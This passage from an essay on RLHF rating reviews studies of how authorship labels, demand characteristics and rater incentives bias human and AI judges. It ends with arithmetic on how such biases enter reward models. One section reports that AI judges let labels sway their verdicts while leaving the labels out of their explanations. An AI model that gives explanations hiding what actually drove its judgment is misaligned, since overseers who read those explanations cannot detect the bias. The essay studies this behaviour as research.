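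In other experiments, telling raters whether an AI or a human wrote the text had little or no effect. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much a message changed people's support for a policy, such as paying college athletes. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had people rate one of two very short stories by the AI model Claude. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two experiments on advice to a friend facing a breakup, and only the second showed a penalty.

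| What people judged | Participants | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Poems and stories, 16 experiments | 27,491 | Ratings 6.2% lower on average |
| News article | 3,861 | Accuracy 0.16 lower on a 5-point scale; support for the policy unchanged |
| Very short stories | 254 | Ratings 0.20 lower on a 7-point scale; not significant |
| Policy messages | 1,601 | Support 1.0 point lower on a 100-point scale; not significant |
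| Relationship advice, first experiment | 641 | No significant change |
| Relationship advice, second experiment | 500 | Quality 0.31 lower and emotional empathy 0.33 lower on a 5-point scale |

These results are closer than they seem. In Todasco and Cesare's study, stories labeled as AI-written scored about 4% lower than stories labeled as human-written (4.52 vs. 4.72), not far from the 6.2% drop in the larger series. With around 80 people per label, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 6.2% drop. Stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37. Todasco and Cesare say that any penalty for the AI label is probably small and that their data also fit no penalty.

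Gallegos and colleagues provide better evidence of a null result. Their study was much larger, and about 92% of the people who saw a label believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average, and the label did not significantly change that increase or people's ratings of the message's accuracy. But the AI label could plausibly have reduced support by as much as 2.9 points compared with the human label, almost a third of the average increase. Among people who believed the labels, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

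Both labels in that study described the author as an expert, either "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert. The word "expert" may have reassured people who would have been warier of a plain AI label. Wang and colleagues' label just named ChatGPT, and it did lower perceived accuracy.

### One rating can fall without the others

Wang's participants thought the article was less accurate when it was labeled as written by ChatGPT, but they supported the policy just as much. A requester who asked only one of these questions would reach a conclusion about labels that depended on which one they chose. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study with a similar result. People who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but they didn't think the advice was worse and were just as willing to use it.

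Festor and colleagues looked for such splits within empathy. Participants rated each piece of advice on its overall quality and on three kinds of empathy:

- cognitive empathy, which means recognising what the other person feels
- emotional empathy, which means sharing those feelings
- motivational empathy, which means wanting to help

In the second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy by 0.21 standard deviations and of overall quality by 0.26, but had no statistically significant effect on ratings of cognitive or motivational empathy. The drop in emotional empathy makes sense, since an AI can plausibly recognise that someone is sad, but many people doubt that it can feel sad with them.

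The three kinds of empathy may differ less than that suggests. The researchers counted a result as significant only if p < .01, and motivational empathy had p = .012. With a slightly looser threshold, the penalty would have been significant on three of the four ratings.

The first experiment probably found no penalty partly because its labels were easy to overlook. Of 931 participants, 288 (31%) couldn't correctly recall their instructions, including who had supposedly written the advice. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a robot or a person, and the share fell to 17%. The researchers excluded these participants from both analyses, but even those who remembered the label in the first experiment may not have thought about it much while rating.

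The text itself affected ratings more than the label did. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher on quality than the human advice, almost twice the label's effect, and people preferred it whichever label it carried. The researchers told both GPT-4 and the human writers to sound human, then picked the most human-sounding advice from each, so the gap may differ for ordinary chatbot answers.

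### Why an AI label lowers ratings

One popular explanation is effort, since people often value work more when they think it took longer. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written, but the ratings for the two labels differed by only 0.20 points. Participants who thought a story took longer did enjoy it more, but they may have guessed a longer time because they enjoyed it.

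Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation for why people give writing lower ratings when it has an AI label. In every experiment where they measured it, people thought the writing was less authentic with the label, and the difference in ratings was no longer significant once they controlled for this. Perceived effort also explained the difference in some experiments, but they measured it less often.

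The evidence for authenticity has the same weakness as the evidence for effort. The researchers randomly assigned only the labels, not how authentic the writing seemed. Someone who dislikes a story because it's labeled as AI-written may call it inauthentic to express that dislike. "Authentic" can also just mean that a person wrote the text, in which case explaining the ratings by authenticity comes close to restating the result.

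People could also be marking AI writing down because they think AI writes badly. Raj and colleagues tested this by having some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, and the penalty stayed about the same. Dandekar's driving videos apparently did change people's choices, but those people had to predict what a car would do next. Someone who has just read a whole story has less need to know what its author can generally do.

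Information about AI did reduce the label's effect in Wang's experiment. Half of the participants first read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI, which said that news media had started using it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and by only about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. If they are right, the penalty for news might shrink as people get used to AI, and it might already be smaller among professional raters, who work with AI every day. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half of the participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

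Readers may also overestimate how much of the work the AI did. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label if they got no definition of "AI-generated" or one that meant the AI had done everything. A definition that gave the AI a smaller role removed the scepticism. Creative writing seems to be different. When Raj and colleagues told people that a human had written the prizewinning stories using an AI model, ratings fell by 0.39 points, the same as when they named the AI as the only author. Perhaps human involvement is enough to reassure readers that a headline is accurate, but not that a story comes from someone's own experience.

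#### Attitudes to AI

Todasco and Cesare found that people who felt more positive about AI were much more willing to recommend stories with an AI label. People whose attitude was one standard deviation more positive rated their willingness 1.17 points higher out of 7 for those stories, compared with 0.39 points higher for stories with a human label. People with negative attitudes preferred the stories with a human label, while people with very positive attitudes did not.

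This would help explain a result in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024). Learning that a writer had used AI lowered people's ratings on average and often made them disagree more about the same piece of writing. A requester who saw only the disagreement might blame careless raters or a vague question.

But attitudes toward AI don't fully explain the penalty. Raj and colleagues found that familiarity with AI made no consistent difference to it. In Festor's experiments, people who liked AI gave higher ratings in general, but accounting for this didn't change the main results. Gallegos and colleagues found a larger penalty among older people, but no significant difference by education, political party or experience with AI.

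#### The kind of quality and the sample

An AI label might matter more for taste than for facts. Raj and colleagues asked some people to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty for the AI label was about the same in both groups. But "objective quality" still leaves plenty of room for taste. One of Queneau's exercises is a better test because anyone can check whether a passage follows its rule of never using the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. It was chosen by 12 of 31 people when the labels were correct and by 6 of 33 when it was labeled as Queneau's. These groups are too small to show that the human label hurt, but it clearly didn't get most people to choose a passage that broke the rule.

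Perceived accuracy did fall in Wang's experiment, even though accuracy is a matter of fact. But readers of an article about a pilot scheme in Wales can't easily check its claims, so the author's identity is one of the few clues they have. As with Beck's emissions tables, beliefs about AI probably matter less when raters can look up the answer.

A small penalty that depends on the question, combined with large differences in study size, would explain most of the mixed results in earlier studies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results were mixed partly because those studies used volunteers instead of representative samples. This can't be the main reason, because Raj, Gallegos, Todasco and Festor all recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and their results range from a reliable penalty to none. Changing attitudes over time don't explain the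 difference well either, since Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, just after Raj and colleagues finished their last experiment.

### What people and AI judges look at

In *Label Effects* (2026), Sun, Wu and colleagues tracked the eyes of 40 people without medical training as each judged 12 answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the rest, and the researchers assigned "human-authored" and "AI-generated" labels independently of the real author. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. As with the relationship advice, people preferred the AI's writing, with trust averaging 3.85 for GPT-4o's answers and 3.62 for the professionals' answers.

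People looked at the label more often when it said a human had written the answer, and at the answer more often when the label said AI. Sun and colleagues conclude that people used the human label as a shortcut and read more critically when they saw the AI label. But an eye tracker records only where people look, and someone may reread an answer because they distrust it or because they are surprised that an AI wrote it so well. People in Haverals and Martin's study also seem to have used labels to save time, since they took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 seconds without them.

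Using the label can be reasonable here. A patient who can't check a claim about a drug has good reason to care who made it, and "a health professional wrote this" would be useful evidence if true. But if a requester wants to know how good the answer itself is, raters need to judge the text, and the label makes that harder.

Sun and colleagues then gave the same task to eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight rated answers higher with the human label, and most differences were statistically significant. For six open models, the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token (a word or piece of a word) when it scores an answer. On average, a token in the label received more attention than a token in the answer, and the gap was larger for human labels.

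The models could still have given most of their attention to the answers. If a label has 5 tokens and an answer has 200, the label can get three times as much attention per token and still receive only about 7% of the total. Sun and colleagues also tried a meaningless label, "[TAG]", which drew more attention than either real one, so high attention isn't a sign of trust. They warn that attention alone can't explain why a model gave a particular score. The label's meaning had more effect on how certain the models were of their scores. They were less certain when they saw the AI label, while the human and meaningless labels gave similar results.

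#### Labels that change the reasons

Haverals and Martin asked their AI judges to explain their choices. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by Queneau and by the same 14 models, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. In 32.5% of 5,846 cases, a model changed its choice when the labels were swapped, and its reasons usually changed too. With correct labels, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the translation of Queneau's Cockney passage. When the same passage was labeled as AI-written, one model called it "nearly incomprehensible".

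*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges most favoured text attributed to experts, followed by text attributed to other humans, language models and unknown sources. The judges almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations, even when the labels changed their verdicts. The explanations sound like judgments of the text, so a company that reads them to check its AI judges could easily miss the label's influence.

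AI judges don't always react to labels more than people do. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and AI judges evaluated online comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more likely to fall for a fallacy when the label said that a human had written the comment, with or without AI help. The AI judges' evaluations stayed fairly stable across labels. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also served as judges in *Label Effects*, where labels did change ratings of trust, so the difference probably comes more from the task than from the models. Judges can find a fallacy by reading the text alone, but their trust depends partly on who they think wrote it.

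#### Whether the habit comes from human feedback

Sun and colleagues worry that training on human preferences may teach models to rely on labels as people do, and Haverals and Martin suggest something similar. If so, replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't remove the bias, and the judges could pass it on to the models they help train.

This is possible, but neither study isolates the effect of preference training, which would require comparing the same model before and after it learned from human preferences. Models could also have learned the habit earlier, from the many complaints about AI writing on the internet. That may even be more likely, because raters who produce training data usually compare two AI answers and so rarely have a human label to favour.

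### Which feedback tasks are most exposed

Labels are most likely to distort comparisons between human and AI text, because they help one side and may hurt the other. In Haverals and Martin's study, people who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passages slightly but significantly more often than Queneau's. With accurate labels, that lead disappeared. A company testing whether its model writes as well as professionals could therefore get a different answer if it told raters who wrote each text.

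Hiding the labels helps, but raters may still guess whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Most of the people who saw Gallegos's message without a label had an opinion on this. If chatbot answers have a recognisable style, raters who dislike AI writing can mark them down even when they are unlabelled.

Labels can also affect absolute ratings. Suppose a company will release a writing assistant only if its stories average at least 4.5 out of 7. Stories that would average 4.7 with a human label would pass, but a 6.2% penalty for an AI label would lower their average to 4.4. The penalty matters less if the company only wants to know whether the new version is better than the last one, as long as raters see the same label for both versions.

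Most RLHF comparisons are between two AI answers, and raters usually know this. Authorship labels should affect these comparisons least, since an equal penalty on both answers doesn't change which one raters choose.

But the label doesn't always affect both answers equally. Suppose a grieving user gets one answer that says "I feel your pain" and another that lists local support groups. The results on emotional empathy suggest that a rater who knows an AI wrote both could find the first one hollow. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about a study in the *Journal of Science Communication*, reports that AI labels made true scientific posts less credible and false ones more credible. If raters reacted to chatbot answers in the same way, knowing that an AI wrote both a true answer and a false one would make it harder for them to choose the true one.

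None of these experiments tested people who rate AI answers for a living. Most participants read between one and a dozen texts, often for a few minutes, and many had probably never judged AI writing before. A professional rater who sees hundreds of AI answers a week may stop thinking about the label or get quicker at noticing the faults that AI answers share.

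## Raters who guess what the researcher wants

A rater who scores a story lower because it has an AI label may really think less of AI writing. Or they may have guessed that the researchers were studying prejudice against AI, and given them the result they seemed to want. The scores would look the same either way. Psychologists have worried about this since the early 1960s, when they began to study how participants guess what a researcher wants and how researchers reveal it.

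### Good subjects and hopeful experimenters

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Another group agreed to take part in an experiment, got the same request and asked "Where?"

Orne studied hypnosis and wanted a task so pointless that only hypnotised people would do it. In one attempt, an experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, took away the participant's watch and left. Each sheet required 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials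 with three or four people per group, so they illustrate how compliant participants can be but don't measure it.

Orne thought participants wanted the study to succeed and wanted to be "good subjects", who work out what the study is meant to show and behave in a way that supports it. Many participants asked afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Orne called the cues that reveal the study's aim *demand characteristics*. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change.

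In a more formal experiment, Orne's laboratory imitated sensory deprivation studies without the deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, but they also had a red "panic button". Ten controls spent the same four hours without the button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly by a lenient standard (p < .10). Cues such as the panic button seem to have been enough to produce some of the symptoms that other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation.

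Around the same time, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal was studying whether researchers' own expectations could change their results, an influence now called an experimenter effect. In one of his experiments, students acting as experimenters showed participants photographs of faces and asked them to rate how successful each person had been, from −10 to +10. Rosenthal had chosen faces that people rated close to zero on average. He told half of the student experimenters to expect average ratings of about +5 and the other half to expect about −5. They all read out the same instructions, and participants heard nothing about either prediction, but the experimenters who expected higher ratings got higher ratings, presumably because their tone or expression revealed what they expected. Some researchers who repeated the experiment did not find the effect.

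Rosenthal also found that paying experimenters for "good results" made the bias much smaller. Orne suspected that the payment made the experimenters too aware of their own wishes, and thought participants might react in a similar way. When the aim is obvious, participants may try especially hard to be honest, so a stronger hint doesn't always have a stronger effect.

### From a cue to a changed answer

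A cue can change a rating in this way only if the rater notices it, infers what the requester wants, is willing to help, and knows which answer would help. Suppose 80% of raters notice a cue, 60% of those infer the right aim, 65% of those want to help, and half of those can tell how. Only about 16% of all raters would then change their answers as the requester hoped, even though at least half of those who reached each step passed it.

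Raters don't have to go through these steps deliberately. Orne thought people played the good subject mostly without realising it. Some psychologists now argue that demand characteristics can create genuine experiences. This may happen in the rubber hand illusion, where people feel that a fake hand is their own. Similarly, raters who gather that a company likes warm answers may start to find warm answers better. Asking these raters to be honest wouldn't change their ratings, because they would already be reporting what they think.

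### The interviewer's phone

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, tested how much people favour a researcher's product. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, who were either auto rickshaw drivers or students at an elite graduate institute. The interviewer introduced herself as a computer scientist trying to improve phone video players. In the main version, she played a short music video on two phones, said that one of them "uses my new player", and asked for an honest opinion on which looked better or whether they looked the same.

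For 200 of the men, the phones, players and videos were identical. Of these men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. With ties excluded, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the interviewer's video an advantage of ln(103/41), or about 0.9 points, roughly three times the bonus that Haverals and Martin's participants gave to a human author. The bias was largest when a foreign interviewer with a translator questioned rickshaw drivers, who preferred her video by 35 to 7.

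In a second experiment, the researchers made one video obviously worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. There were 50 men in each group:

| Participants | Whose player showed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
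| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The drivers' 27–19 preference for the foreign interviewer's blurry video could be due to chance, but the increase from 4 to 27 is far too large for that. The researchers can't tell whether her status or the presence of a translator caused the increase.

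Dell and colleagues conclude from the men's comments that participants seemed to believe what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos, for example, told the interviewer, "You are having a better frame rate." It's hard to be sure the men weren't lying to be polite, since a polite person can also invent reasons, and another man asked the interviewer not to "be cross with me if it wasn't the right one".

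The script also told the men that the player was new, which may have made them expect it to be better. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people compare pairs of identical mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. They labelled one item in each pair "old" and the other "new", and up to 77% of participants preferred the one labelled "new". Novelty could therefore explain much of the preference in Bangalore. It can't easily explain why the drivers favoured the blurry video more when the interviewer was foreign, because both interviewers called their player new. But that difference was only just significant (p = .049).

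### Putting limits on the effect

Researchers usually don't know what their participants have guessed. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) shows how to bound the distortion these guesses could cause by deliberately giving participants hints in both directions.

Let $a$ be the average answer people would give if they didn't care what the researcher wanted. Let $a^+$ be the average after a hint to go higher, and $a^-$ the average after a hint to go lower. Then

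$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

This holds if people on average go along with the hints, and if the hints are at least as strong as anything participants would have picked up by themselves. The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between two conditions, 1 and 0:

$$a^-_1 - a^+_0 \;\le\; a_1 - a_0 \;\le\; a^+_1 - a^-_0$$

A researcher could use this to check the penalty for AI labels. Suppose AI-labeled stories average 4.3 after a downward hint and 4.5 after an upward one, while human-labeled stories average 4.7 and 4.9. The label's real effect is then between 4.3 − 4.9 = −0.6 and 4.5 − 4.7 = −0.2, so raters' wish to please the researcher can't explain the whole penalty. If the hints had moved the averages further, say to 4.1 and 4.7 for AI labels and 4.5 and 5.1 for human ones, the limits would be −1.0 and +0.2, and there might be no real penalty.

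De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, including dictator and ultimatum games, investments and a test of effort. For the weak hint, the researchers told people that they expected participants to do more, or less, "than they normally would". For the strong hint, they asked people to do more, or less, in a sentence that began "You will do us a favor if you".

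The gap between the upward and downward versions of the weak hint averaged 0.13 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant in most tasks. For the strong hint, the gap averaged about 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.13 would move an average person to about the 55th percentile, and 0.6 would move them to about the 73rd.

In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Paying them by the point raised their effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations when estimated with the weak hints, and by between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain why people worked harder for money. The researchers estimated that people valued pleasing them about as much as a 20% increase in the pay rate.

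In another experiment, people played a game first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% changed their play in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't change it and 5% did the opposite. Most people therefore seem willing to help when asked directly, and too few do the opposite to spoil the method.

Responders in the ultimatum game were among the most sensitive to weak hints, with a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. That is close to the effect Treiman, Ho and Kool found in their first experiment on training an AI, but much smaller than the effect in their second. Participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted could therefore explain some of Treiman, Ho and Kool's results, but probably not all.

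The method's weak point is its assumption that the hint is stronger than what people had already picked up. This is plausible for a ten-minute online study, but less so for a rater who has spent months learning what one company likes, since a single sentence about the company's expectations may add very little.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes the results of political surveys. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people prefer news outlets that favour their own party by having them choose between items from Fox News, MSNBC and USA Today. Some people read nothing about the study's purpose, some got a hint that it was about news outlets, and some read the hypothesis. In a later survey, the researchers told some people to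 expect a preference for friendly outlets and others to expect the opposite.

The difference between experimental conditions didn't grow in any of the experiments when people knew what the researchers hoped to find. In one survey, people who knew the hypothesis of the news experiment were slightly less likely to confirm it, which would fit Orne's idea that participants may overcorrect to avoid being biased, but this didn't happen again in the next survey.

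Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for supporting the hypothesis, to find out whether people were unwilling or unable to help. In one experiment, participants said whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and the hypothesis was that they would be more reluctant to attack a democracy. The bonus widened the gap in support for attacking a democracy versus a non-democracy by 14 percentage points among Mechanical Turk workers. It had a smaller, borderline effect in an experiment on welfare, and no detectable effect in samples from a survey company. The researchers concluded that most people were largely unable to produce the desired result.

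The participants may not have been paying attention. About a third of those who were told nothing about the study's purpose could pick the right hypothesis from a list afterwards. On Mechanical Turk, stating the hypothesis outright in the first survey raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that roughly half still didn't know it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a 2019 blog post, discusses a similar objection by Sood. If Sood is right, the surveys are reassuring about careless participants but less informative about careful ones.

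Mummolo and Peterson partly answer this by looking separately at people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey and were therefore presumably more attentive. Among those who had guessed it without being told, the next experiment's effect was 6 percentage points larger, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if the increase was real and came entirely from a wish to please, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

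Other experiments have also found little effect from hinting at what the researcher wants. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could create a false result by giving strong, opposite hints to the two groups in a comparison. They tested this on four classic results from behavioural economics, with participants from a laboratory, Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and the hints never made an effect vanish or reverse. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested explicit cues on 2,254 people and found no evidence that the cues changed their responses. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough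 to deal with them.

### Why Bangalore was different

The men in Bangalore could please the interviewer just by pointing at her phone. Pleasing the researchers was much harder for most people in the political surveys. Someone reading about a democracy with nuclear ambitions would have to realise that others were reading about a non-democracy, and that sounding more reluctant to attack would help the researchers. De Quidt's strong hints, which told people exactly which way to change their responses, had effects between those in Bangalore and those in the political surveys.

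The interviewer was also standing next to them, while the survey respondents never met anyone. The respondents therefore couldn't pick up the kind of signals that Rosenthal's experimenters probably gave, and disappointing someone was much less awkward. Cost probably doesn't explain the difference, because people in de Quidt's games often had to give up money to comply, whereas a survey answer is free.

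The strength of people's own opinions also matters. When the videos were identical, the men had no other basis for choosing between them. When the interviewer's video was clearly worse, 76% of the students rejected it. Likewise, raters' guesses about what the company would like should matter most when two chatbot answers are about equally good.

Like participants in the Bangalore test, raters comparing two chatbot answers see both options and can easily favour either one. But they usually don't know which answer the company hopes will win. If the answers come from an old model and a new one, without labels, a rater who wants the new model to win can't favour it unless the writing reveals which answer is which. Raters can much more easily favour qualities the company generally likes, such as caution or bullet points, because they can see those in the text.

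### What paid raters have to lose

Orne's volunteers wanted to help science, but paid raters also want to keep their jobs. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject a piece of work, and the worker may then not get paid. Each rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters use to decide who can take their tasks. De Quidt and colleagues, for example, accepted only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, criteria they describe as fairly standard. A worker who had completed 600 tasks would no longer qualify if 30 of them were rejected.

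The threat may be weaker than it sounds. Sood points out that survey answers were still noisy after researchers screened workers by a 95% threshold, and mentions research on inflated online reputations. If requesters approve nearly everything, workers have less reason to worry, though they don't know in advance which requesters will be strict.

Test items can put pressure on raters even when rejections are rare. Suppose one in every ten comparisons is a hidden test item, for which the company's researchers have already chosen the answer. A rater prefers answer A but thinks there is a 70% chance that the researchers chose B. By that estimate, B has a 70% chance of passing if this is a test item, and A has a 30% chance. Nobody checks the other comparisons, so B is the safer choice when the rater can't tell which kind this is. The test items could therefore also change raters' answers to the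 comparisons that nobody checks.

How much this matters depends on what the test items reveal. Meta tested whether raters could spot the only relevant response among four, and knowing the right answer told them nothing about Meta's taste. OpenAI picked raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better. Choosing people who already agree changes whose judgments the company collects without changing how anyone judges. But if raters know that agreement counts and continue to be tested, they have a reason to predict the researchers' answers instead of giving their own.

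Feedback makes it easier for raters to guess what a researcher wants. The people in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys read one sentence about the hypothesis and never found out whether their answers had supported it. A rater who regularly gets work back with corrections can learn, without being told, that the reviewers dislike jokes or reward a disclaimer. Such raters could be much better at giving requesters what they want than the online studies suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving similar raters different feedback and then having them judge the same new answers.

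### Being watched while using an AI

Raters can also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching but don't know what that person wants. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people labelled 50 blurred images each by choosing from 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each choice, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

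All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half of them also knew that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The instructions were neutral about whether using the AI was good or bad.

People who expected the review switched to the AI's answer in about 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% for the others. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they followed it about 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, versus 80.9% for the others, although their first answers had been just as good. By Almog's rough estimate, the guesses they made in place of the AI's suggestions were right only about a quarter of the time. They also had a slightly lower chance of winning the bonus.

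The review couldn't affect their pay, and they would probably never see the researcher again. The most likely explanation is that they didn't want to look lazy or dependent. Before the call, 42 people in the reviewed group said it made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the other group. An exploratory analysis found that the drop in AI use came mostly from non-white participants, but the groups were too small for this to be more than suggestive.

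This experiment is closer to real rating work than most, since labelling images is a common way to produce training data. A company that monitors how often its raters accept an AI's suggestions may be hoping to catch people who accept everything without looking. But the monitoring could also lead careful raters to reject suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, which would make the labels worse.

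### When pleasing the requester is the job

Psychologists try to hide their hypotheses, but a company writes instructions to tell raters what it wants, so it would be odd to call following those instructions a demand effect. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar exception for experiments in which the researcher stands in for an employer, because the wish to please an employer may be part of what the experiment is meant to study.

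One way to tell useful compliance from contamination is to imagine adding the rater's guess to the written instructions. If the ratings would still tell the requester what they were collected to find out, acting on the guess is part of the job. If the extra sentence would defeat the purpose, the guess contaminates the ratings even when nobody writes it down. The answer depends on the purpose as well as the guess:

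| What the rater guesses | What the ratings are for | Could the guess go in the instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants medical answers to recommend seeing a doctor | Training a model to follow company policy | Yes |
| The company wants medical answers to recommend seeing a doctor | Finding out which answers patients prefer | No |
| The company hopes its new model will win | Deciding whether the new model is better | No |
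| The company believes a certain claim is true | Checking whether the claim is true | No |

This largely matches Coyne's three roles, since only raters who extend the designers' judgment should try to predict what the designers would say.

The guess also has to be correct. Suppose reviewers praise several answers that happen to be long, and a rater concludes that the company likes length. If the company wouldn't put "prefer longer answers" in its guidelines, the rater is applying the wrong standard. The people in Almog's experiment made a similar mistake if they expected the researcher to think better of them for ignoring good advice. Reviewers' feedback can therefore distort ratings even when the company is entitled to set the standard.

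The test is harder to apply when a company uses the same ratings, or the same raters, for more than one purpose. A company may reasonably train raters to share its researchers' taste and use their choices to build a model. If it then asks those raters whether the model is better than competing models, they may choose it because it has learned the taste they were taught. That result would be a fair measure of whether the training had worked, but a misleading measure of which model the company's customers would prefer.

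## What a model learns from altered judgments

If a sentence in the instructions makes raters slightly more likely to prefer cautious answers, the reward model learns from their choices without learning their reasons. The sentence's effect on the trained model depends on whether it changes raters' judgments of both answers in a comparison equally, and on how hard the company trains the model to earn a high reward.

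### Shifts that cancel and shifts that remain

The Bradley-Terry formula can include framing if each answer's score gets a second term, $\delta$, for the amount by which the task description raises or lowers that answer in raters' eyes:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_A+\delta_A)-(r_B+\delta_B)]}}$$

If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are equal, they cancel. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, and learning that an AI wrote both answers lowers each score by 0.3. The scores become 1.2 and 0.2, but the gap is still 1, so 73% of raters still choose A.

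The shift remains in absolute ratings, so a company that adds a sentence about AI authorship between two monthly evaluations may conclude that its model has got worse. Some developers also turn ratings into comparisons by having raters score each answer separately and treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. The shift cancels in these comparisons too, but only if raters score both answers under the same description. If they score B before the description changes and A afterward, A's lead falls from 1 to 0.7.

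A description can also make raters more or less careful. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap between two scores by a number representing the rater's reliability. If a dull description halves that number for everyone, a gap of 1 acts like a gap of 0.5, and only 62% choose A. The reward model still ranks the answers in the same order, but it learns smaller differences between their scores.

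When raters compare two answers, a shift tied to a feature of the answers doesn't cancel if only one answer has that feature. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is worded cautiously and the other plainly, and the instructions lead raters to score cautious wording 0.5 higher. Raters will then choose the cautious answer 62% of the time and the plain one 38%. A reward model that fits these choices will also score cautious wording 0.5 higher.

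Collecting more data would make the company's estimate of the bonus more precise but wouldn't correct it. The estimate would usually fall between about 0.1 and 0.9 with 100 such comparisons, and between 0.46 and 0.54 with 10,000. The right bonus is zero, because the answers are equally good.

If only half of the raters see the sentence, the overall split is 56% to 44% and the learned bonus is about 0.25. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, do similar calculations for the strain of rating distressing material for long periods. In one of their examples, a fifth of judgments become 15 percentage points more likely to favour one kind of answer, which moves an even split to 53–47 and produces a bonus of about 0.12. They made these numbers up to illustrate a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to framing.

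A large workforce offers less protection than it seems to, because hiring more raters doesn't reduce the average shift if the new raters work under the same conditions. And if raters who share a workplace tend to make similar choices, each one adds less information. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are about as informative as answers from 48 independent people.

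A bonus of 0.5 has little effect on one-sided comparisons. If the correct answer, Ramaphosa, leads Zuma by 4 points, giving the bonus to Zuma lowers Ramaphosa's share from 98% to 97%. But a reward model that learns the bonus from close comparisons may apply it to every cautious answer it scores.

### How training can enlarge a small bonus

If the last stage of RLHF worked perfectly, the new model would produce answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

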